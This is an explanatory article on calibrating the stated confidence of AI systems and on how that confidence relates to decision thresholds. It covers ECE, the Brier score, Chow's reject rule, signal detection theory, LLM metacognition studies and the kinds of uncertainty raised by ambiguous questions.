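# Calibration of stated confidence in AI systems that must act under uncertainty

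## Stated confidence and what it means for it to be calibrated

Many AI systems give a *stated confidence* with each answer or action, which is the probability the system reports that the answer or action is right, in figures or in words such as "almost certain". For example, a language model that sorts a hospital's repair reports must mark each one urgent or not urgent, and it might write "urgent, 90%". The percentage is the system's confidence in whichever mark it chose, so "not urgent, 90%" means the system gives a 10% chance that the report is urgent.

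Stated confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with frequency: of all the marks the system gives at 70%, about 70% turn out right. Weather forecasters worked with this idea long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

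where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. They compared two image classifiers. The average confidence of a small five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was right more often, and its confidence ran well above its accuracy. A system can therefore get better at its task while its confidence becomes less trustworthy.

Calibration is a property of a group of answers, not of any single answer. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited models that pick from a list of options and return a probability for software to act on. If such a model is calibrated and labels a message "billing" with a probability of 0.97, then about 97% of all the answers it gives at 0.97 are right, but this particular label may still be wrong. The group must also resemble future cases for its calibration to apply to them. Brom set a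 cut-off on English messages so that one of these models, Jev 1.13, would be right in 95% of the cases it decided alone. The 95% held in only 8 of 51 other locales.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the numbers used. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong 30%. A system that reports 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong discriminates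 perfectly but is miscalibrated, because none of the answers it gives at 95% is right.

### Ten reports and their calibration error

Suppose the hospital later checks ten of the marks. The last column is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the mark was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| Report | Mark | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
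|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of gas in the kitchen | Urgent | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Person stuck in a lift | Urgent | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Water through a ward ceiling | Urgent | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Squeaking office chair | Not urgent | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Faded sign in the car park | Not urgent | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Outside door that will not lock | Urgent | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| Burnt smell, gone by morning | Urgent | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
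| Slow drain in a washroom | Not urgent | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| Pharmacy fridge alarm, since reset | Not urgent | 80% | Wrong | 0.64 |
| "Heating odd again" | Urgent | 80% | Wrong | 0.64 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts one figure on miscalibration. The definition of perfect calibration covers every possible value of confidence, which no finite set of answers can test, so the calculation sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$ and weights the gap by the bin's share of the answers:

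$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The marks above fall into two of ten equal-width bins. At 90% all five are right, a gap of 0.10. At 80% three of five are right, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

If every percentage were replaced with 80%, the system's overall accuracy, there would be only one bin, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.80. The ECE would fall to zero, a perfect score, but the hospital would lose its only clue to which reports deserve a second look. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls such a replacement "absurd". In its comparison, the method that came second overall was among the worst on ECE.

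The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With four bins instead of ten, answers given at 80% and 90% confidence share a bin, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE for the same ten answers is 0.05. Lin, Lan and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that such choices can change which method looks best.

ECE also has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, which in the table is 0.85 − 0.80, or 5 points. The study tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a 9-point excess. The direction of the error varied between question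 sets. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, while nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.45, so the sorting system scores 0.145. Stating 80% confidence on every report scores 0.16. The sorting system therefore does better on this measure, although it did worse on ECE.

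A little algebra shows why. Suppose a system believes its answer has probability $q$ of being right and reports $c$. The penalty it should expect is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The stated confidence $c$ affects only the first term, which is smallest when $c = q$ and larger for any other value. This makes the score a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the reporter states the probability it believes. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a system can lower its ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even when it has information about which answers are more likely to be correct.

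Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, was concerned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster could find it easier to play the scoring system than to analyse the weather. Under his score, where lower is better, ten rain forecasts got 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time, which was how often it had rained, would have got 0.42. (His formula counts rain and no rain separately, so both figures are twice what today's formula gives.) He also remarked that good agreement between forecast and frequency does not show how useful the forecasts are; the most useful ones are close to 0% or 100%.

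In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts that make Brier's remark exact. Suppose the system uses only $K$ different values of confidence. It states the value $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions out of $N$ and is right in a share $f_k$ of them, and its overall accuracy is $\bar{o}$. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

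Reliability is calibration error with the gaps squared, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the spread of the actual frequencies around the average. It is zero if answers are right equally often at every confidence level, whether 80% or 90%. It is subtracted because separating answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely lowers the score.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms are easier to read as differences between the scores of three sets of numbers. The first set contains the values the system stated, the second replaces each stated value with the frequency observed for it, and the third uses the overall observed frequency for every case.

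| Numbers used for the ten reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 90% and 80% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.145 |
| Recalibrated: 100% and 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.120 |
| Flat average: 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

Reliability is what recalibration would save, 0.145 − 0.120 = 0.025. Resolution is what the recalibrated numbers gain over the flat average, 0.160 − 0.120 = 0.040. Base uncertainty is the score of the flat average itself, 0.160, and the sum comes out: 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.160 = 0.145. (It comes out exactly because the confidence values repeat. Where a bin holds a range of values, a small remainder is left over.)

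The middle row needs some caution, since five correct marks don't justify claiming 100%, but the direction is right. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe a practical difference between the two parts in weather forecasting, where statistics can correct reliability after the fact but cannot improve resolution. Someone with enough past cases can relabel 80% as 60%, but if every answer is marked 80%, relabeling can't separate the answers that are more likely to be right from the rest.

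Base uncertainty makes it hard to compare systems by Brier score, because it depends only on how often each system is right. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than the hospital's sorter, even though it has no discrimination. A Brier score reported without the accuracy therefore gives rather little information about confidence.

The difference between calibration and resolution matters on real models too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small open models of the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The models' verbal confidence had a lower ECE than a score based on how far ten sampled answers agreed (0.033 against 0.068). But it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier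 score (0.171 against 0.147), so choosing by ECE would have meant choosing the less informative measure. Once recalibrated, the verbal scores stayed close to the average, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never went above 50%.

An estimator can score well on all of these measures and still be no use for choosing between two different answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and an estimator that based its confidence only on how hard each question was, not on the answer given. The estimator had a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. The paper calls such an estimator uninformative in practice, which is slightly too strong, because a hospital could still use it to decide which reports to check.

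### Where the number comes from

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. The model computes a probability for each piece of text it produces, so they can use the probability of its answer or of the option letter it chose (*token probability*). They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase (*verbal confidence*). They can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If they have access to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), they can also train a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer will be right. These signals are not interchangeable. In the Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between raw verbal confidence and the other signals they measured. A person reading the answer normally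 sees only verbal confidence.

A field labelled "confidence" can hold different quantities. Brom found three in the two systems he audited. Suppose a model gives 90% to "urgent" and 10% to "not urgent". Laya, an open model, would return 0.90 under one label and 0.53 under another. The 0.53 measures how far the probabilities are from an even split. Jev would return 0.80, because its formula rescales the top probability so that an even split counts as zero. Only the 0.90 is a probability of being right, so a hospital that read Jev's 0.80 that way would expect twice as many errors as the model's probabilities imply.

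### Why it matters once a system acts

A confidence figure has consequences when a person or a program uses it to decide whether to go ahead, check, or hand the case over. Guo and colleagues gave the examples of a diagnostic network that passes the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle. With language models, the reader often makes this decision. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing earlier research, note that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. An agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, may have no reader between steps. It can then act on a confident mistake in its plan, and a confidence figure given only with the final answer comes too late to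 prevent those actions. Lin and colleagues therefore ask when such a system should defer, re-plan, ask or stop.

Discrimination and calibration affect these decisions differently. Discrimination determines how much the system can take over. If the hospital lets the model handle the reports marked 90% and sends those marked 80% to a person, that person checks only half the reports, and both errors are among them. If the model marks every report 80%, the hospital can only check all of them or none. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), on the automated marking of students' answers, measures this directly as the share of cases a system can handle alone while accuracy stays above a target.

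When stated confidence is calibrated, the hospital knows what error rate it is accepting. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm errors and delays do, which is separate from the confidence itself, but the hospital can't weigh those harms properly if the stated confidence doesn't match how often the system is right. The 80% reports in the table were wrong twice as often as the figure implied, so a manager who decided to tolerate one wrong mark in five would have got two in five.

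Developers of language models seldom publish the calibration figures such a manager would need. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figures, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report included calibration, but later releases dropped it. An organisation that wants to act on a current model's percentages therefore has to measure their calibration on its own cases.

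## Confidence and the threshold for acting are two different quantities

The *decision threshold* is the confidence above which answering or acting is better for a system than holding back. We can easily calculate it once we know how bad a mistake would be and how bad holding back would be.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and *abstention* (declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else) earns 0. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving it is worth on average

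$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda .$$

This is at least as good as the 0 from abstaining when

$$q \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A system with a confidence of 0.7 should answer if an error loses as many points as a right answer gains (λ = 1). The threshold is then 0.5, and the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If an error loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains (λ = 9), the threshold rises to 0.9 and the expected score falls to 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2.0 points, so the system should abstain. Its confidence is 0.7 in both cases, so abstaining does not show that the system has become less sure.

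In practice, abstaining usually carries a penalty too. If handing a repair report to a person loses $d$ points through staff time and delay, the threshold falls to (λ − $d$)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 and $d$ = 2, it is 0.7 instead of 0.9. If abstaining does as much harm as a mistake, the threshold is zero and the system should always act on its best guess. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) therefore assumes that the penalty for rejecting a case is larger than for a right answer and smaller than for a wrong one.

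The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the best expected result. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate to the share of characters the machine rejects. In the usual modern form of *Chow's rule*, an error has a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and a rejection a loss of $r$. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, the best policy for any number of classes is to pick the most probable one if its probability exceeds 1 − $r$, and otherwise to reject. This is the same threshold as above, with $r$ = 1/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 corresponds to $r$ = 0.1.

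Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that his rule performs badly when the estimates contain large errors. For example, the hospital sorter's marks at 80% confidence were right only 60% of the time. With λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the manager acts on these marks and expects to gain an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on each. The actual average is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. The threshold is correct for λ = 3, so the loss comes entirely from the miscalibrated confidence.

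### What a reader loses when costs enter the report

Suppose developers built a system for a setting where errors do serious harm, so it lowers the confidence it reports. It has a 0.7 chance of being right and writes "40%". A reader with λ = 9 correctly abstains. A reader with λ = 1 also abstains, because 40% is below 0.5, and gives up an expected 0.4 points. The second reader cannot tell whether "40%" means a probability of 0.7 lowered for safety or an actual probability of 0.4.

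Anyone with enough past cases could measure a constant margin and correct for it. They can't do this if the margin varies with how bad the system assumes different mistakes would be, or if the system reports several probabilities as the same number. The extreme case is a system that only answers or abstains. With a threshold of 0.9, it abstains whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.1.

The best-known human example comes from weather forecasting. According to a much-repeated story, the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, exaggerated small chances of rain on purpose. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 American locations with the rain that fell. It rained on 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain. Most forecasts between 40% and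 90% were well calibrated.

The statistician Nate Silver explained the motive in a newspaper article quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012). He said viewers forgive a forecast of rain when the day turns out sunny but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain spoils their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage on Econlib, an economics website, Silver calls the exaggeration deliberate.

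Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose, offered a technical explanation. The channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather rather than the percentages directly, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the underlying numbers to fit. The program counted any chance below 30% as dry weather and seemed to treat all chances in that range as nearly the same. Both explanations could be true, since a company may be slow to fix a tool whose errors suit its audience. But the study measured only the bias, and the evidence for the motive is what Rose told Silver.

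The bias may also have changed since then. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined forecasts from 2008 to 2010 at 734 stations. The channel's day-ahead forecasts were too high by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the cool half of the year and 0.6 points in the warm half. Forecasts from the National Weather Service, the government forecaster, were slightly too low.

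Whatever its cause, the exaggeration helped some readers and harmed others. A builder, for example, might be able to cover fresh concrete for $100 or risk losing $1,000 if rain spoils it. Covering it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%, so the builder covers it when the forecast is 20%. But it rains after only 5.5% of such forecasts, which makes the expected loss from leaving the concrete uncovered $55. The builder therefore wastes an average of $45 each time, because the forecast already includes an allowance for other people's losses, such as a spoiled picnic.

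### One choice, and the average over all choices

A single decision shows only which side of the threshold the confidence lies on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the rejection cost is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8, and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The paper uses this to train classifiers that learn when to reject without estimating probabilities. That may be enough for an organisation whose costs never change. A separate confidence figure is useful when several readers have different costs, or when the costs change after training.

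Decisions at different stakes reveal more about a system's confidence than a single decision does. If a system answers when λ = 2 and abstains when λ = 4, and its choices follow the formula, its confidence lies between 0.67 and 0.80. Testing the system at stakes between these two would narrow the range further.

The same fact explains why rewarding a system for decisions at one threshold does not make it state its probability. At λ = 1, a system that would be right with probability 0.7 gets the same reward whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99, since both lead the reader to act. Its expected reward falls only if it reports a value below 0.5. For every difference in the reported value to affect the reward, the reward must cover every threshold, as the Brier score does. The statistician Mark Schervish gave the general result in 1989, and the case of the Brier score can be shown in a few lines.

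The reader's threshold is $t$ = λ/(1 + λ). A reader who acts on a wrong answer loses λ, and one who passes up a right answer forgoes a gain of 1. Dividing both losses by 1 + λ puts all readers on the same scale, and the losses become $t$ and 1 − $t$. If the system reports confidence $c$ to readers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those with a threshold of $c$ or less act, and the rest abstain.

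If the answer is right, the readers who abstained lose, and the total is

$$\int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 .$$

If the answer is wrong, the readers who acted lose, and the total is

$$\int_0^c t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 .$$

If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results equal $\tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2$. The Brier score is the average of $(c-y)^2$, so it is twice the average loss of readers who take the stated confidence at face value, with every threshold weighted equally.

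The derivation also shows that a false report harms only the readers whose thresholds lie between the true probability and the reported one. Suppose the probability is 0.7 and the system reports 0.95. Readers with thresholds below 0.7 still act, and those with thresholds above 0.95 still abstain. Readers in between act when they should not, and a reader with threshold $t$ loses $t$ − 0.7 on average. Adding up their losses gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95-0.7)^2$, or about 0.03, which is half the penalty for misreporting in the earlier Brier score formula.

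Weighting every threshold equally, as the Brier score does, can suit a particular user badly. Only 1% of the thresholds lie above 0.99, which is where a user's threshold falls if a wrong answer loses more than 99 times what a right answer gains. If a system is right with probability 0.98 and reports 0.999, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0004. A user with λ = 99 who believes the report acts on it and loses an average of 1.0 points each time (0.98 − 99 × 0.02 = −1.0). Other weightings produce other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, weights each threshold by 1/($t$(1 − $t$)), so it emphasizes the extremes far more. The choice of weighting also matters to developers who use scoring rules as training rewards.

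### Sensitivity and criterion

Since the 1950s, psychologists have used *signal detection theory* to separate evidence from willingness to act. The theory describes an observer who must sort cases into two kinds, such as urgent and not urgent. Each case produces some amount of internal evidence, which is higher on average for urgent cases, but the ranges for the two kinds overlap. The observer says "urgent" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for each kind, measured in standard deviations.

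Two observed rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate $H$ is the share of urgent cases the observer calls urgent, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of the others that the observer also calls urgent. If $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr].$$

An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. Suppose the hospital then announces that missing an urgent report is a disaster, and the observer moves to 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The criterion drops to about −1, while $d'$ stays at about 2. The observer has become readier to say "urgent" but is no better at telling urgent reports from non-urgent ones.

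Deciding whether a report is urgent is a first-order judgement. Estimating how likely that decision is to be right is a second-order judgement, which psychologists count as *metacognition*. AUROC scores these second-order judgements, but it also depends on how good the observer is at the first-order task. An observer with a high $d'$ makes mistakes mostly on cases close to the criterion, where the evidence is plainly weak, so those mistakes are easy to flag.

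*Meta-$d'$* corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the *M-ratio*, the share of the available evidence that the ratings reflect. A value of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence used in the first judgement.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In separate tasks, the models judged whether a text was positive or negative (20,000 items), whether a sentence came from speech or writing (10,000 items), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence (10,000 items). After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

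| Model | Task | $d'$ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Spoken or written | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Spoken or written | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
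| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Spoken or written | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All the M-ratios are below 1, so each model's ratings left out some of the evidence behind its answers. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changed, so the fall reflected the drop in $d'$ rather than a loss of self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank results differently. For example, DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the second.

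A hospital choosing which answers to check still needs AUROC. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer, because a low value means the model's confidence reports could improve without the model getting better at the task. Servajean and Servajean caution that the M-ratio may depend on task performance and on a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Psychologists long thought it was independent of both, but recent work has challenged that.

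In a second series of experiments, they left out the confidence ratings and told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. This should shift the criterion so that the model gives that answer less readily. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion was −1.21 when one answer was risky, −0.13 with no mention of risk and 1.00 when the other answer was risky. Across all models and tasks, 25 of the 27 comparisons between prompts showed a statistically significant shift in the expected direction, although three of the shifts may be too small to matter. Sensitivity should have stayed the same and mostly did, but it changed in four comparisons, by as much as 41% for GPT-5 on the missing-word task. Mentioning the stakes can therefore affect how well a model tells the cases apart, as well as how readily it gives each answer.

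### Whether sampling temperature works like a criterion

Language models have a setting, *temperature*, that looks like a criterion. It controls how random the choice of each next word is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a high one it picks less probable words more often. Temperature changes how the model's scores are converted into probabilities without changing the scores the model computes, much as a change in payoffs shifts a person's criterion without changing what the person sees.

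Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the comparison on two versions of Llama-3-8B and on Mistral-7B. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. He measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in each answer. If temperature only shifted the criterion, AUROC would stay the same. The criterion did move, but AUROC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures, many times the 0.016 he had allowed for in advance. Accuracy fell too, from 59% to 34% for the base version of Llama-3 on one of the two question sets.

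He attributes the failure to temperature's effect on the answer. A higher temperature can make the model produce a different answer, and the confidence is then about that answer instead. In a human experiment, the picture on the screen stays the same whatever the payoffs are.

The rise in AUROC is less certain than the other results, because Cacioli's marking program often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. The July 2026 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the problem, corrects the marks and adds the model Gemma-2-9B. The old program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. On the corrected marks, accuracy still fell as temperature rose, but in three of the four models confidence stayed about equally informative between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. With either set of marks,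 temperature is not a criterion, because it changes how many answers are right, whereas moving a cut-off along a fixed set of answers only changes which of them the system gives.

The same paper explains why meta-$d'$ does not suit open questions. The measure needs a first choice between two options to supply the $d'$, and a model asked for the capital of a country makes no such choice. An analyst can use "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but then $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of results and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli replaced it with

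$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})},$$

the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that knowing the confidence removes. It ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base Llama-3. When he kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 17 points for Gemma-2 (from 63% to 80%) and by 26 for Llama-3 (from 48% to 74%). So far the new measure has added little to AUROC, which put the four models in the same order.

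The correction also removed the most striking claim of the paper's earlier versions, that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. A survey from the same month, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), still cites an earlier finding from this work, that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in exactly opposite orders, but Cacioli no longer reports M-ratios for these data. All the models he tested are small, and he warns that the corrected marks still contain errors.

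### Monitoring, control and the response criterion

Signal detection theory mostly concerns people who have to choose between two answers, but witnesses and exam takers can usually decline to answer. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith proposed a model of that situation in 1996. In it, a person first retrieves a candidate answer. *Monitoring* then estimates the probability that the answer is right. *Control* compares the estimate with a *response criterion*, a minimum probability that depends on the rewards and penalties. The person volunteers the answer if the estimate meets the criterion and withholds it otherwise.

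In their experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions twice, once when they had to answer every question and once when they could skip. The forced round showed what people could recall and how confident they were in it, and the free round showed how they used that confidence to decide whether to answer. When they could skip, people gave the answers they were most confident in. When wrong answers carried a heavier penalty, they skipped more questions, and a larger share of the answers they gave were right. Being able to skip helped much less on deceptive questions, where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

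The scheme applies to AI systems almost unchanged. Stated confidence is the output of monitoring, and the response criterion is the decision threshold. The scheme also treats control as a separate step, which the threshold formula leaves out. This step can fail even when a system has well-calibrated confidence and accurate information about the penalties, because the system may not compare the two. If too many of the answers a system volunteers are wrong, the cause may be poor monitoring, a criterion that is too low for the penalties, or control that doesn't use the confidence. Each needs a different fix, but the accuracy of the volunteered answers doesn't show which one is needed. Telling the causes apart requires an experiment like Koriat and Goldsmith's, which collects an answer and a confidence rating for every question and separately records which answers the system would have volunteered.

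### Whether there is a probability behind the choices

All of this assumes that a system has a probability to report. Some philosophers have long doubted that such a probability exists apart from behaviour. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, measured a person's degree of belief by the bets they would take. On this view, a system is disposed to answer at some stakes and abstain at others, and "its probability is 0.7" only summarises those dispositions. Writing "70%" would be another action shaped by training, rather than a direct report of an underlying quantity.

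The technical side of the objection is harder to dismiss. From a system's choices, an experimenter can infer only the combination of its probability and how heavily it weighs errors. For example, one system might have a probability of 0.67 and weigh errors exactly as instructed, while another has a probability of 0.80 but, because of its training, treats every error as twice as bad as the stated penalty. By the formula, both switch from answering to abstaining at λ = 2, so their choices would be the same however many stakes the experimenter tried.

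The distinction between confidence and the threshold for acting survives even on the dispositional view, because a probability summarises a system's choices over a range of stakes, while a decision to abstain at λ = 9 is a single choice. A system has a probability in Ramsey's sense if and only if a single number fits its choices at different stakes, and an experiment can show when no number does.

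Checking the answers also distinguishes the two systems with the same switching point. If the answers on which the switch comes at λ = 2 turn out to be right 80% of the time, a hospital needs the 80% figure, and the early switch is extra caution that it can remove or keep. Servajean and Servajean similarly hold that what matters for managing risk is whether the ratings predict correct answers, and they make no claim about whether the models genuinely monitor themselves.

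A stated probability is useful if it matches how often the system is right and stays the same when only the costs change. This is a weaker standard than the word "confidence" suggests, and both conditions can be tested without settling what the system believes. Passing those tests would not show that the number influences what the system does, since an agent could report a well-calibrated 70% and choose its next step on some other basis.

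## What a system can be unsure about when a question is ambiguous

The threshold formula takes the probability of a right answer as given, but sometimes it isn't clear what a right answer would be. Suppose a hospital has two alarms on its second floor, and a nurse asks an AI assistant for the date of "the last alarm test up there". The assistant may give the correct date for one alarm and still mislead the nurse, who meant the other. A question is *ambiguous* when it has more than one reading or more than one right answer, and a stated confidence of "90%" can then mean several different things.

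### Five sources of uncertainty

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with other sources of uncertainty. The table separates five sources by what would reduce each one.

| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Will this old pump fail this month, if one in twenty like it does? | Nothing available today |
| Missing knowledge | In which year did the maker stop selling this pump? | Looking it up, or a model with better training |
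| Several readings | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Asking which film |
| Several right answers | What is one part of the fire triangle? | Nothing needs reducing, since heat, fuel and oxygen are all right |
| Hidden facts | "Heating odd again": is the ward cold, or is a radiator noisy? | Going to look |

The snake question comes from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026). Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one.

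Training can supply missing knowledge but not hidden facts, though the two can look alike because the system lacks a fact in both cases. For example, a model could learn from better training when the maker stopped selling the pump, but not whether a radiator is cold this morning or which cards an opponent holds.

One question can also involve several sources of uncertainty. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" as an example of a question with several right answers. But a doctor would choose between the drugs partly based on the patient's kidney function and other medicines, so some of the uncertainty is about facts the question doesn't state.

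Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the world that more data can't remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the limits of what the system has learned, so more data or better training can reduce it. Chance and missing knowledge fit this division, but the other three sources don't fit it well.

When a question has several readings, a system can reduce its uncertainty by asking which one was meant, as Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?*. Researchers often count this uncertainty as aleatoric anyway, because a better model still couldn't tell which film the asker had in mind. When a question has several right answers, nothing needs to be resolved. When facts are hidden, the uncertainty is irreducible for a system that can only read the repair report, but reducible for one that can send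 someone to look. In 2009 the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty generally depends on what the person building a model sees a way to reduce.

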